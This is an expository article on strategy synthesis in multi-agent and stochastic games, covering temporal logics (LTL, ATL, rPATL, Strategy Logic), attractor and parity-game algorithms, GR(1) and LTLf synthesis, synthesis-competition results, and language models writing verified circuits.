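# Strategy synthesis for multi-agent systems: computing strategies that guarantee a quantitative property against all opponents

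## What does it mean to guarantee a property against all opponents?

Strategy synthesis is a family of computer science methods for computing how an agent, or a group of agents, should act so that a requirement holds whatever everyone else does. The methods start from a mathematical model of a system in which several parties make decisions, such as robots sharing a building, an attacker and a defender on a computer network, or a self-driving car among other road users. The user states the requirement in a formal language. An algorithm then either returns a strategy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far, or establishes that no strategy can meet the requirement.

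A requirement typically combines a condition on behaviour over time with a number. The condition might be that a robot eventually reaches a charging point, or that two vehicles never collide. The number might be a probability, an expected cost or a long-run average.

Simulation shows how a strategy performs against the opponents that were simulated. A synthesised strategy comes with a bound that holds for everything the opponents can do in the model, including behaviour that is unanticipated or irrational. How far the bound can be trusted in the real system therefore depends on the model's accuracy. The strategy may also do much better than the bound against opponents pursuing other goals.

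### Origins

Strategy synthesis has roots in logic and game theory. In 1962 the logician Alonzo Church posed what became known as the synthesis problem, which is to construct a digital circuit that satisfies a given logical formula relating its inputs to its outputs. The circuit does not control its inputs, so it must respond correctly to every possible input sequence, as if an opponent were choosing the inputs.

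The element of chance came from game theory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied a two-player game in which the current state and both players' moves determine the first player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. They credit Shapley with proving that it has a stationary equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that depend only on the current state and are best replies to each other. Shapley assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped that assumption, which matters for machines meant to run indefinitely.

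*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the full account of ATL, a logic for stating what a group of agents can enforce. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2012; longer version 2013) extends ATL with probabilities and expected costs and calls the result rPATL. Their program, PRISM-games, checks rPATL statements against a model. Šimaitis's doctoral thesis (2013), which has the same title as the 2012 paper, added the part that constructs strategies.

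### States, actions and plays

A game has a finite set of states. Each state describes everything relevant to the problem, such as the positions of two robots and whether a door is open, and has labels such as "goal" or "hazard" that a requirement can refer to. At each state, the agents choose from their available actions. Their choices determine the next state or, in a stochastic game, the probability of each possible next state. In a concurrent game, all agents choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. In a turn-based game, only one agent chooses at each state. This is a special case of a concurrent game in which every other agent has only one available action.

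In a small example of a turn-based stochastic game, a robot starts at a state s0 and tries to reach a goal. It can take the stairs, where it may break down, or a corridor that leads to a state c, where an opponent controls a door.

| State | Who chooses | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | robot | take the stairs | goal with probability 0.7, breakdown with probability 0.3 |
| s0 | robot | take the corridor | c |
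| c | opponent | open the door | goal with probability 0.9, breakdown with probability 0.1 |
| c | opponent | send the robot back | s0 |

After an arrival or a breakdown the game stays where it is for ever.

A play is one complete run of the game, an infinite sequence of states. In the play s0, c, s0, c, goal, goal, … the opponent sends the robot back once, then opens the door, and the robot gets through. A play can also alternate between s0 and c forever, because the opponent never has to open the door.

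The robot can guarantee 0.7 by taking the stairs. The corridor would give it 0.9, but only if the opponent opens the door, and the opponent can instead send the robot back every time it returns. Some mixture of the two routes might guarantee more than 0.7. This is hard to tell by inspection because what the robot can guarantee at c depends on what it can guarantee at s0, and vice versa, so a method has to evaluate the two states together.

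### One strategy against every counter-strategy

A strategy for an agent is a function that assigns an action to every history, which is a finite beginning of a play. A randomised strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions instead. Once every agent has a strategy, exactly one play results if the model contains no chance and nobody randomises. Otherwise, the strategies and the model's probabilities together determine how likely each set of plays is, so "the probability that the robot reaches the goal" is a definite number.

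A coalition is the set of agents for whom one wants to compute strategies. All the others are its opponents. The coalition guarantees a property from a state s if

*there is a strategy σ for the coalition such that, for every strategy τ of the opponents, the property holds when the agents play σ and τ from s.*

The order of "there is" and "for every" is central to the meaning. The coalition commits to σ first, and that same σ must work against every τ, including the one best suited to defeat it. Swapping the two phrases gives the weaker claim that the coalition has some answer to every opponent strategy, perhaps a different one each time, and may choose it knowing what the opponents will do.

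The definition has only two sides, however many agents take part. Chen and colleagues turn a game with many players into a coalition game, in which player 1 controls every state that belongs to a coalition member and player 2 controls all the others. The opponents may be unrelated in reality, but treating them as one player does no harm because "every strategy of the opponents" already includes the cases in which they act together. It also doesn't matter whether they can coordinate their random choices, as *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) explains. Once the coalition has fixed its strategy, the opponents face a Markov decision process, an optimisation problem under chance, in which they can bring about the worst outcome for the coalition without randomising.

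The members of the coalition cannot always be merged into a single player. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, points out that when all agents see the whole state and play deterministically, a list of individual strategies is equivalent to one function that prescribes joint actions. This equivalence can fail when the members need to randomise and move simultaneously. Brice and colleagues give the example of two robots that have to move an object past a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes left or right while the environment opens one side. If both robots choose the open side, the object goes through. If both choose the closed side, it stays put and they try again. If they choose different sides, they break the object.

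If the robots share a coin that the environment cannot see, they always push the same way. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/2, so they eventually get the object through with probability 1. Without a shared coin, each robot has to toss its own. Whichever side the environment opens, both robots pick it with probability 1/4, both pick the closed side with probability 1/4, and they pick different sides and break the object with probability 1/2. They try again if both pick the closed side, so they eventually succeed with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. No pair of independent strategies can guarantee more.

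In the same game, the robots can guarantee a success probability of only 1/3 when they must commit to a strategy first. If the environment had to commit first, the robots could agree on a side that its strategy opens with positive probability, both push that way every time without randomizing, and succeed with probability 1. This reverses the quantifiers, because the robots' strategy can now depend on the environment's instead of having to work against every environment strategy.

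The value of a state is the best probability, or other kind of payoff, that the coalition can guarantee from it. In turn-based stochastic games, the value is the same whichever side commits to its strategy first. Chen and colleagues rely here on a general theorem about two-player games, which states that for any threshold q, either the coalition can keep the probability of its objective at q or above, or the opponents can keep it below q. So the example with the stairs has a single right answer, and the opponent can prevent anything the robot cannot guarantee.

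Concurrent games lack this property if the agents do not randomise. In a small example from Alur and colleagues, two players each choose 1 or 2, and a proposition p becomes true if the choices match. Player 1 cannot enforce p because player 2 may pick the other number, and player 2 cannot prevent p because player 1 may pick the same number.

### Finding a strategy and checking one

Verification, in the narrow sense, checks whether a given strategy meets the requirement against every opponent. Once the strategy is fixed, the coalition has no choices left, so the remaining task is to find the opponents' best reply. For example, the robot might follow the rule "try the corridor once, and if the opponent sends you back, take the stairs". The opponent then only decides whether to open the door, which lets the robot reach the goal with probability 0.9, or send it back, which lowers that probability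 to 0.7. The rule therefore guarantees exactly 0.7. Synthesis is the harder task of searching through all rules to determine whether any guarantees more.

The literature also uses "verification" and "synthesis" more loosely. For Šimaitis, verification means deciding whether the coalition has a suitable strategy, and synthesis means constructing it. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) instead distinguishes them by who controls the choices in a model. Verification checks that a property holds however a malicious environment behaves, while synthesis finds choices for a controller, such as a vehicle's navigation system, that make the property hold. A game contains both kinds of choice. In practice, deciding whether a strategy exists and constructing one are closely related, because checking whether a coalition can achieve an objective reduces to a synthesis problem on the two-player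 coalition game.

### Conditions on behaviour over time

The standard language for conditions on a whole play is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for specifying reactive systems in 1977. It has a handful of operators, which apply to a play from a given position onwards:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the following state.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some state, and p holds at every state before it.
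- F p ("eventually"): p holds at some state, now or later.
- G p ("always"): p holds at every state from now on.

The last two are abbreviations. F p is the same as "true U p", and G p is the same as ¬F ¬p, where ¬ stands for "not". The label "broken" marks the state after a breakdown. The play s0, c, s0, c, goal, goal, … satisfies F goal, G ¬broken and ¬broken U goal. It does not satisfy X goal, because the second state is c.

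Much of LTL's usefulness comes from nesting its operators. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, since from every position there is a later one where it holds. F G p means that from some point on p always holds. The formula G(request → F delivery) requires a delivery after each request, with no limit on the delay. Where delay matters, some logics add a bounded until operator, U≤k, so that p U≤k q requires q to occur within k steps.

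### Saying who can enforce what

LTL describes plays but does not specify which agents bring them about. ATL adds a coalition to the temporal condition. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ holds at a state q if the members of C have strategies, one each, such that every play that can result from q when they follow those strategies satisfies ψ. Alur and colleagues also describe this as an infinite game. In each round a protagonist chooses moves for the agents in C, then an antagonist chooses moves for all the other agents, and the protagonist wins if the resulting play satisfies ψ. Najib remarks that the antagonist gains no advantage from seeing the coalition's move first, because an opponent facing a fixed deterministic strategy can already work out that move from the history. This argument fails when the coalition randomises.

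Older logics such as CTL (computation tree logic) can express only that a condition holds on all plays or on some play. ATL includes both as extreme cases. With an empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ requires ψ on every play, and with all agents in the coalition, the formula requires ψ on at least one play. Coalitions between these extremes matter in practice. For example, a protocol that governs several processors' access to shared memory should not lock any processor out for good. Alur and colleagues note that engineers had written this requirement in CTL, where it means that all the processors could together arrange for processor a to read and write eventually. The ATL version replaces "on some play" with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩, which requires that a can get access no matter what the others do.

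Coalition formulas can sit inside one another. Alur and colleagues model a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. The train asks to enter, the controller may grant, refuse or delay, and a train with a grant may enter or give up its permission. One requirement is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬granted) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside).

In every reachable state where the train is outside without permission, the controller has a strategy that keeps it outside forever. At the start, the formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F inside is false because the controller can put off the request indefinitely, but ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F inside is true.

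In ATL, each temporal operator must come directly after a coalition, whereas ATL* allows any LTL condition there. For instance, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬request ∨ G F grant) means that agent a can ensure that either requests eventually stop for good or grants keep occurring forever. No ATL formula expresses this. ATL* can also express Church's question, since an LTL specification ψ is realisable, meaning that some strategy can guarantee it, exactly when ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ holds in a model that admits all possible inputs and outputs.

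Neither logic can refer to a particular strategy, since the strategies stay hidden inside the brackets. Strategy Logic gives them names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman first proposed such a logic for two-player turn-based games, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalised it to many agents who move concurrently. Its formulas can introduce a strategy x with "there is" (written ⟨⟨x⟩⟩) or "for all" (written x), and then assign it to an agent a with (a, x). The ATL* formula ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩G ¬fail, in a system whose third agent is γ, becomes

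⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩z(α, x)(β, y)(γ, z)(G ¬fail).

Once strategies have names, one can assign the same x to both α and β, or place ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ after the quantifier for z so that β's strategy may depend on γ's. One can also compare what happens under two different strategies, which ATL* does not allow. According to *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), this is why ATL* cannot express the Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Strategy Logic can express it by requiring that no agent gains by deviating, according to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). However, Mogavero and colleagues proved that no fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the formula can bound the time needed to check formulas of the full logic. The fragment that allows only a single goal at a time is no harder to check than ATL*.

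### Probability, expected cost and long-run average

In ATL the robot at s0 is in a hopeless position. The logic has no probabilities, and if one treats chance as a further opponent then ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F goal is false, because either route may end in a breakdown. rPATL asks for less than certainty. Its formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] holds at a state if the coalition C has a strategy under which ψ has probability at least q, for every strategy of the other agents. For the robot,

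⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.7[F goal]

means that the robot has a strategy that takes it to the goal with probability at least 0.7, whatever the opponent does. The formula is true at s0 because of the stairs. If the opponent joins the coalition, ⟨⟨robot, opponent⟩⟩P≥0.9[F goal] is true as well, since the two can agree on the corridor and an open door. Kwiatkowska and colleagues combine a probability with a deadline and a hazard in ⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩P≥0.75[¬hazard U≤10 goal]: robot 1 can reach its goal within ten steps, without passing through a hazard first, with probability at least 0.75.

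A query can also omit the threshold and ask for the probability itself. The query ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩Pmax=?[F goal] returns the value of the state, sup_σ inf_τ Pr(F goal), where σ ranges over the robot's strategies and τ over the opponent's. This is the highest probability of reaching the goal that the robot can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, whatever the opponent does. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker interprets such a query as assuming that all players outside the coalition try to minimise the same probability.

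Expected cost needs one more ingredient, a number attached to each state. Let every visit to s0 or c take one minute, and let goal and broken take none. Then

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩R^time≤1[F (goal ∨ broken)]

means that the robot has a strategy under which the expected time until the trip is over, one way or the other, is at most one minute, whatever the opponent does. Taking the stairs achieves this too.

If the target is the goal alone, the robot might never reach it, and it is unclear what total to assign to such a play. Chen and colleagues let the user choose among three conventions. A play that misses the target can count as infinity, as the total it accumulated, or as zero. For the stairs, these conventions give expected times of infinity, 1 minute and 0.7 minutes respectively. Infinity suits the aim of finishing quickly, and the accumulated total suits the use of a resource such as energy. Zero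 suits rewards that a designer wants to withhold from a process that never finishes.

The expected cost can be low even if a few rare plays have enormous costs. When this matters, Chen and colleagues provide another kind of requirement, which limits the cost of each play that counts as a success. For example, it can require that, with probability greater than 0.9, the coalition succeeds while spending no more than 100 units.

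A long-run average suits systems that run forever, where the sum of the weights would grow without limit. The mean payoff of a play with weights r0, r1, r2, … is the limit of (r0 + … + r(n−1))/n as n grows, or the lower limit if these averages do not converge. It does not depend on any finite number of early weights, however large.

Najib gives an example with two warehouse robots that serve a left and a right loading bay. From a staging point they must both choose the same bay, and a delivery there earns that bay's production line 4 points. Other traffic may block the aisle, in which case the robots go to a recovery state and each line loses 1 point, but it cannot block them twice in a row. Suppose it blocks whenever it can while the robots alternate between the bays. The left line's weights then repeat in the pattern 0, −1, 4, 0, −1, 0, which sums to 2 over six steps, a mean payoff of 1/3.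 Chen and colleagues had left long-run averages out of rPATL because they make practical implementations complex, but the 2017 version of PRISM-games supports them for certain classes of game. Najib attaches them to the coalition modality of ATL*.

### How much a strategy must remember

A strategy can depend on the entire history. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, so one can write it as a table with one entry per state. "Always take the stairs" is memoryless, but "try the corridor once, then take the stairs" prescribes different actions on different visits to s0, so it needs one bit of memory to record whether the robot has already tried the corridor. In general, a finite-memory strategy consists of a finite set of memory values, a rule for updating the value at each step, and a rule that picks an action from the current state and the current value.

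The warehouse robots also need memory. Suppose they only have to serve both bays infinitely often, G F left ∧ G F right. Without memory, the robots make the same choice every time they are at the staging point. If they choose the same bay, the traffic can leave the aisle clear forever, and the robots never visit the other bay. If they choose different bays, they always end up in recovery, where they again have one fixed choice and serve at most one bay. A controller with two memory values is enough, since it only has to remember which bay it served last.

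Alur and colleagues note that memoryless strategies suffice for simple ATL objectives, namely reaching a set of states or staying within one. Memoryless strategies also suffice for the probability of eventually reaching a target in a turn-based stochastic game, and for expected cost under the first two of the three conventions. Under the zero convention, the coalition may have to remember how much it has collected, because a failure wipes out the whole sum and the safer route becomes more attractive as the sum grows. Deadlines also require memory, since the best action can depend on how many steps are left.

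A strategy may need memory to guarantee an ATL* condition, but on a finite game without chance a finite amount is always enough. Alur and colleagues conclude that one can build such a strategy as a finite-state controller, which runs alongside the system and makes it follow the strategy.

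## How is a winning strategy built when nothing is left to chance?

When a game involves no chance and no player randomises, there are no probabilities to compute. From each state, the coalition either can or cannot force a play that meets the requirement. An algorithm has to find the states where it can, and record a strategy as it does so. A small example is a turn-based game in which a robot represents the coalition and a single opponent represents everyone else.

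### Working backwards from the goal

Suppose the robot has to reach a goal. The standard algorithm starts at the goal and works backwards, building up a set W of states from which the robot is certain to arrive. At first W contains only the goal. In each round the algorithm adds

- every robot state that has at least one edge into W, and
- every opponent state whose edges all lead into W.

The computation starts with W as the set of goal states and adds states to it in rounds. A robot state is added if at least one of its edges leads into W, because the robot picks its own moves. An opponent state is added only if every edge leads into W, because the opponent may take any of them. The computation stops when a round adds nothing new, and the finished set is the attractor of the goal.

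Here is an example with a goal g, two robot states and two opponent states.

| State | Who moves | Edges lead to | Joins W in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | robot | g, r1 | 1 |
| o1 | opponent | g, r2 | 2 |
| r1 | robot | o1, o2 | 3 |
| o2 | opponent | r1, g | 4 |

Only r2 joins W in round 1, because the robot can go straight from there to g. Now both edges of o1 lead into W, so o1 joins next. The robot can then move from r1 to o1, so r1 joins. After that, both edges of o2 lead into W, so o2 joins too.

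The same computation produces the strategy. Whenever a robot state joins W, the algorithm records an edge from it to a state already in W, which gives r2→g and r1→o1. Under this strategy every move, including the opponent's, leads to a state that joined in an earlier round. The play therefore reaches g after at most three moves from r1 and four from o2.

Knowing which states are winning is not enough to build a winning strategy. Every state here is winning, so a robot that moves from r1 to o2 is still in a winning state. But if the robot always makes that move, the opponent can keep sending it back to r1 forever. The order in which the states joined the winning set rules out this loop.

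Without the edge r2→g, no state joins in round 1, so the attractor contains only g. The opponent can then keep the robot away from g forever by moving o1→r2 and o2→r1. In any game, the opponent can keep a play that starts outside the attractor from ever entering it, because robot states outside have no edge into the attractor and opponent states outside have at least one edge that avoids it.

In symbols, let Pre(W) be the set of states from which the robot can force the next state to lie in W. The algorithm computes

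W₀ = {g}, Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ Pre(Wᵢ)

until the sets stop growing. The result is a least fixed point, the smallest set that contains g and gains nothing when one adds Pre of it. A careful implementation looks at each edge once. For each opponent state it counts the edges that do not yet lead into W, and it adds the state when the count reaches zero. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

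### Staying safe

A safety requirement, such as never entering a hazard, is the same problem with the roles swapped. One computes the opponent's attractor to the hazard, which is the set of states from which the opponent can force a visit. From any state outside this set, the robot can avoid the hazard forever.

The swap works because these games are determined, meaning that from each state one side has a winning strategy. Bruyère (2017) notes in *Computer aided synthesis* that a theorem of Martin establishes this for a very broad class of objectives. The theorem does not identify the winner or describe a winning strategy, so finding them still requires algorithms.

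In the example, suppose g is now a hazard and the only edge from o2 leads to r1. The opponent's attractor to g contains o1, since the opponent can move from there to g. It does not contain r1, where the robot can choose o2, or r2, where the robot can choose r1. The robot stays safe with r1→o2 and r2→r1, the same loop that kept it from the goal before. Any move that stays outside the attractor is safe, so the robot does not have to follow an order.

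One can also compute the safe set directly by starting with all states except the hazard and repeatedly deleting those from which the robot cannot be sure of staying within the remaining states. The result is a greatest fixed point, the largest set of hazard-free states within which the robot can stay.

### Checking ATL from the inside out

These two computations are already enough for ATL, in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ says that the coalition C can enforce a condition. Alur and colleagues check a formula from its smallest parts upwards. For each part they compute the set of states where it holds, and then treat the result as a new label on those states. Each coalition modality takes one computation with Pre_C(W), the set of states where the members of C have a joint action that leads into W whatever the others choose:

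- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X p holds on Pre_C of the p-states.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(p U q) holds on the attractor of the q-states, where only p-states may join.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p holds on the largest set of p-states in which C can keep the play.

The railway crossing shows how this goes. The model has three states with the train outside the gate (idle, requested and granted) and one with the train inside. The requirement was

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬granted) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside).

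The computation evaluates the inner part, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside, first. It starts with the three outside states and deletes "granted", because the train can enter from there. The other two remain, because the train can only stay or ask at "idle", and the controller can refuse at "requested". The computation labels these two states "lockable", so the whole formula becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬granted) → lockable). This is true everywhere, because "idle" and "requested" are the only outside states without a grant.

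A label can replace a coalition formula because the formula's truth depends only on the state. The inner coalition chooses its strategies afresh, whatever its members were doing before. The total time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, so ATL checking is polynomial when the model lists every state and transition. But a model described with 30 yes/no variables may have a billion states.

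For ATL\*, the bottom-up procedure is the same, but a coalition's goal can now be any LTL condition. Evaluating each modality therefore requires an automata-based method instead, which the tool ATL\*AS also uses.

### From an LTL formula to a controller

The two warehouse robots must serve a left and a right loading bay infinitely often, G F left ∧ G F right, while traffic may block their aisle but never twice in a row. No single state satisfies this condition, so there is no target state to work backwards from. The solution is to run a finite automaton alongside the game. The automaton reads the labels of the play one at a time, and its state records what matters about the past.

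The usual choice is a deterministic parity automaton, in which the current state and the label determine the next state. Each state has a number, and the automaton accepts a play if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Three states are enough for the two bays.

| Automaton state | Number | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A: left is due | 1 | B after "left", otherwise A |
| B: right is due | 1 | C after "right", otherwise B |
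| C: round complete | 2 | B after "left", otherwise A |

The number 2 recurs for ever exactly when the robots keep serving both bays.

The next step combines the automaton with the game. A state of this product is a pair, such as (staging point, B). A move in the game changes the first component, and the automaton then updates the second based on the new label. Each pair has the same number as its automaton state. The result is a parity game, which the robots win if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even.

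In a parity game, whichever side can win from a state can do so with a memoryless strategy. Here the robots go left from the staging point when the automaton is in A or C, and right when it is in B. If traffic blocks them, the automaton state does not change and they try the same bay again. In the original game, this strategy is a finite-memory controller whose memory is the automaton state. Since A and C lead to the same action, one can merge them, leaving the two memory values the robots needed.

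An algorithm that goes back to Wiesław Zielonka also uses attractors to solve the parity game itself. If the largest number in the game is even, the algorithm sets aside the robot's attractor to the states with that number and solves the remaining smaller game recursively. If the opponent wins nowhere in the smaller game, the robot wins everywhere, because the play either keeps returning to the largest number or eventually stays in the smaller game, where the robot wins. If the opponent does win somewhere, it also wins from every state in its attractor to those states, and the algorithm removes that attractor and solves the rest again. When the largest number is odd, the two sides swap roles. The repeated solving can make the algorithm slow on some games.

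The automaton has to be deterministic because the robot acts before the play is over. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a play if some sequence of choices meets its acceptance condition. This works for judging a finished play, but during a game the right choice may depend on moves the opponent has not made yet.

### Why the automaton can be doubly exponential

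A formula with n parts can require a nondeterministic automaton with about 2ⁿ states, because each state has to record which parts must still come true. Making that automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially again, because the deterministic automaton has to track every state the nondeterministic one could be in, and a set of 2ⁿ states has 2^(2ⁿ) subsets.

Some requirements do need an automaton this large. Suppose the opponent sends a list of n-bit numbers, then a signal, then one last number, and the requirement is that the last number appeared in the list. An LTL formula whose length grows roughly with n² can express this by comparing the numbers bit by bit. When the signal comes, a deterministic automaton must have recorded which numbers were in the list, because any number could come last. There are 2ⁿ possible numbers, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ)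 possible sets. That is 256 sets for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5.

Every method for LTL synthesis, including this one, takes doubly exponential time on some formulas. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) credits Pnueli and Rosner (1989) with showing that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means an algorithm can solve it in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and every other problem with such an algorithm reduces to it.

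On many formulas, however, a program needs only a small part of the automaton. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a synthesis program, SemML, that exploits this. It labels each automaton state with formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied. For example, G(r ↔ X g) requires a grant g at exactly those steps that follow a request r, so after a request, what remains is "g now, and the original formula from here on". SemML can work out the next states from such a label alone, so it builds the automaton piece by piece and keeps checking whether the part built so far already contains a winning strategy. A machine-learning model suggests where to explore first. A bad suggestion slows the search but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a strategy that wins.

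### GR(1): recurring assumptions and recurring guarantees

Another way round the blow-up is to restrict the formulas. GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, allows requirements of the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F bₙ).

If every assumption aᵢ holds infinitely often, every guarantee bⱼ must too. A specification can also contain initial conditions and rules about single steps, which determine the game graph.

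Suppose there is now no limit on how often warehouse traffic can block the aisle. The aisle could stay blocked forever, so no strategy can guarantee G F left ∧ G F right. The robots can still guarantee G F clear → (G F left ∧ G F right), which requires them to serve both bays infinitely often if the aisle is clear infinitely often.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues set out the algorithm in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2012). It needs no separate automaton. For one assumption a and one guarantee b, the winning set is

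νZ. μY. νX. (b ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬a ∩ Pre(X)),

where μ stands for a least and ν for a greatest fixed point. A state belongs to the set for one of three reasons. In b ∩ Pre(Z), the guarantee holds now and the robot can force its way to a state from which it can start all over again. In Pre(Y), the robot can get one step closer to such a state, as in an attractor. In ¬a ∩ Pre(X), the assumption is false at the moment and the robot can wait without losing ground.

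Waiting does no harm. If the assumption keeps coming true, every wait ends and the robot gets closer to b, and if it stops, the implication holds anyway. With several guarantees, the strategy also keeps a counter to track which one is due next. The number of steps needed to compute the strategy grows at most quadratically with the number of states, where each step handles a whole set of states at once.

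A strategy can also satisfy the implication in an unintended way, by making the assumption false. A robot that parks in the aisle forever meets the specification above if its own presence counts as a blockage. Assumptions are therefore best limited to things the robot cannot influence.

Many requirements fit the GR(1) pattern, but far from all do. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) tests programs that infer a specification from example runs. Of 60 specifications from the collection of the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP, 22 contained patterns explicitly outside GR(1). The same experiments suggest that keeping assumptions separate from guarantees is useful in itself. All 121 GR(1) specifications that the programs inferred were realisable, compared with 39 of the 51 that a program inferred in unrestricted LTL.

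### LTLf: tasks that end

Many tasks end, such as a robot's delivery. LTLf can specify them because it interprets LTL over finite sequences. In LTLf, G p means that p holds up to and including the last state, and X p is false at the last state because there is no next one. G F p and F G p, which differ over infinite sequences, both mean that p holds at the last state. The robot decides when to stop, and the sequence up to that point must satisfy the formula.

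*Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The procedure first translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts a finite sequence if it ends in a final state. The robot wins as soon as it reaches a final state, so a single attractor computation, in time linear in the number of states, finds the states from which the robot can force a win and records the moves that do so. The controller plays these moves and stops when it reaches a final state. The paper's own method computes the attractor over pairs of a state and a set of goals, so one computation shows which combinations of conflicting goals the robot can guarantee.

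Synthesis from LTLf is still doubly exponential in the worst case. The requirement about the list of numbers concerns a finite stretch of play, but its finite automaton is just as large. Synthesis from LTLf does not, however, require making an automaton over infinite sequences deterministic or solving a parity game. In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also solve the reachability game while they are still building the automaton. They store the automaton as binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of large sets, and their program outperformed existing ones on their benchmarks.

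Because finite-trace techniques are simpler, researchers are now applying them to plays that never end. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into LTLf+, whose formulas put LTLf conditions on the finite beginnings of an infinite play. For example, a formula can require that infinitely many of these beginnings satisfy a given condition.

### What the programs can solve

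SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, compares programs on a shared collection of specifications. The 2025 LTL synthesis track had 1,586 specifications. Schmitt and colleagues report that ltlsynt won by solving 1,297 and that SemML came second with 1,295. This small gap is weak evidence about the methods, because Křetínský and colleagues traced SemML's result to a crash on new benchmarks that was trivial to fix.

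They then ran four programs on 1,585 of the 2025 benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table shows how many each program solved when it only had to decide whether a specification is realisable, and when it had to build a finite-state machine or a circuit.

| Program | Decide only | Finite-state machine | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
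| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

All four solved 924 of the benchmarks in under ten seconds, and none solved 128 of them in the time allowed, so the differences come from the remaining few hundred.

Schmitt and colleagues instead asked general-purpose language models to write circuits for the competition's specifications in Verilog, a hardware description language. If a specification was unrealisable, the model had to write a circuit for the environment that defeats every possible system. A model checker, which examines all possible runs, then either proved the circuit correct or returned a run that violates the specification. The language model could use that run to repair its circuit. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92%, after two rounds of repair. With its reasoning switched off, it solved 123. Gemini 3.1 Pro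 went from 1,193 at the first attempt to 1,355 after repair.

The language models lead the competition winner by 170 but SemML 2.0's circuits by only about 90, and they did not run on a computing budget comparable to that of the conventional programs. Their guarantee is as good as a conventional tool's because it comes from the model checker. However, we learn nothing about a specification when the language model fails, whereas the automata method always reaches an answer given enough time and memory.

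One of the benchmarks suggests why writing a circuit directly can help. A completion detector has to raise a signal only after each of 27 clients has reported since the last signal. An automaton that lists its states one by one needs a state for each set of clients that have reported, or about 134 million states. The Verilog version stores the same information in a 27-bit register and takes a few lines.

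Schmitt and colleagues also asked the language models for circuits that work for any number of clients, a problem no algorithm can solve in general. The models did almost as well on this as on the fixed sizes. But the model checker could test only particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition, so the guarantee covers only those numbers.

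## How is a strategy found that guarantees a probability or an expected cost?

In most states of a game with chance, neither side is certain to win. A robot that takes the stairs may arrive or break down, so an algorithm has to compute, for every state, the highest probability of arriving that the robot can guarantee. This probability is called the state's value. The algorithm then has to find a strategy that achieves it. The games here are turn-based, with one player representing the coalition and another representing all its opponents.

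### The value equations

Suppose the coalition wants to reach a goal. Let V(s) be the value of state s, and let δ(s, a, t) be the probability that action a leads from s to t. An action is worth the weighted average of the values of the states it can lead to:

V(s, a) = Σₜ δ(s, a, t) · V(t).

The coalition prefers the action that is worth most, and the opponent the one that is worth least. The values therefore satisfy these equations:

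- V(s) = 1 at the goal, and V(s) = 0 where the goal is out of reach.
- V(s) = maxₐ V(s, a) where the coalition chooses.
- V(s) = minₐ V(s, a) where the opponent chooses.

In the running example, the stairs at s0 are worth 0.7 and the open door at c is worth 0.9. The other two actions, taking the corridor and sending the robot back, only lead from one of these states to the other. This gives

V(s0) = max(0.7, V(c)), V(c) = min(0.9, V(s0)).

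When the objective is to reach a goal, both sides have optimal strategies that are memoryless and do not randomise, so only two of the robot's strategies need to be compared. Always taking the stairs guarantees a probability of 0.7, while always taking the corridor guarantees 0, because the opponent can send the robot back every time. The value of s0 is therefore 0.7, and no mixture of the two routes guarantees more. The value of c is also 0.7, since the opponent's best move there is to send the robot back.

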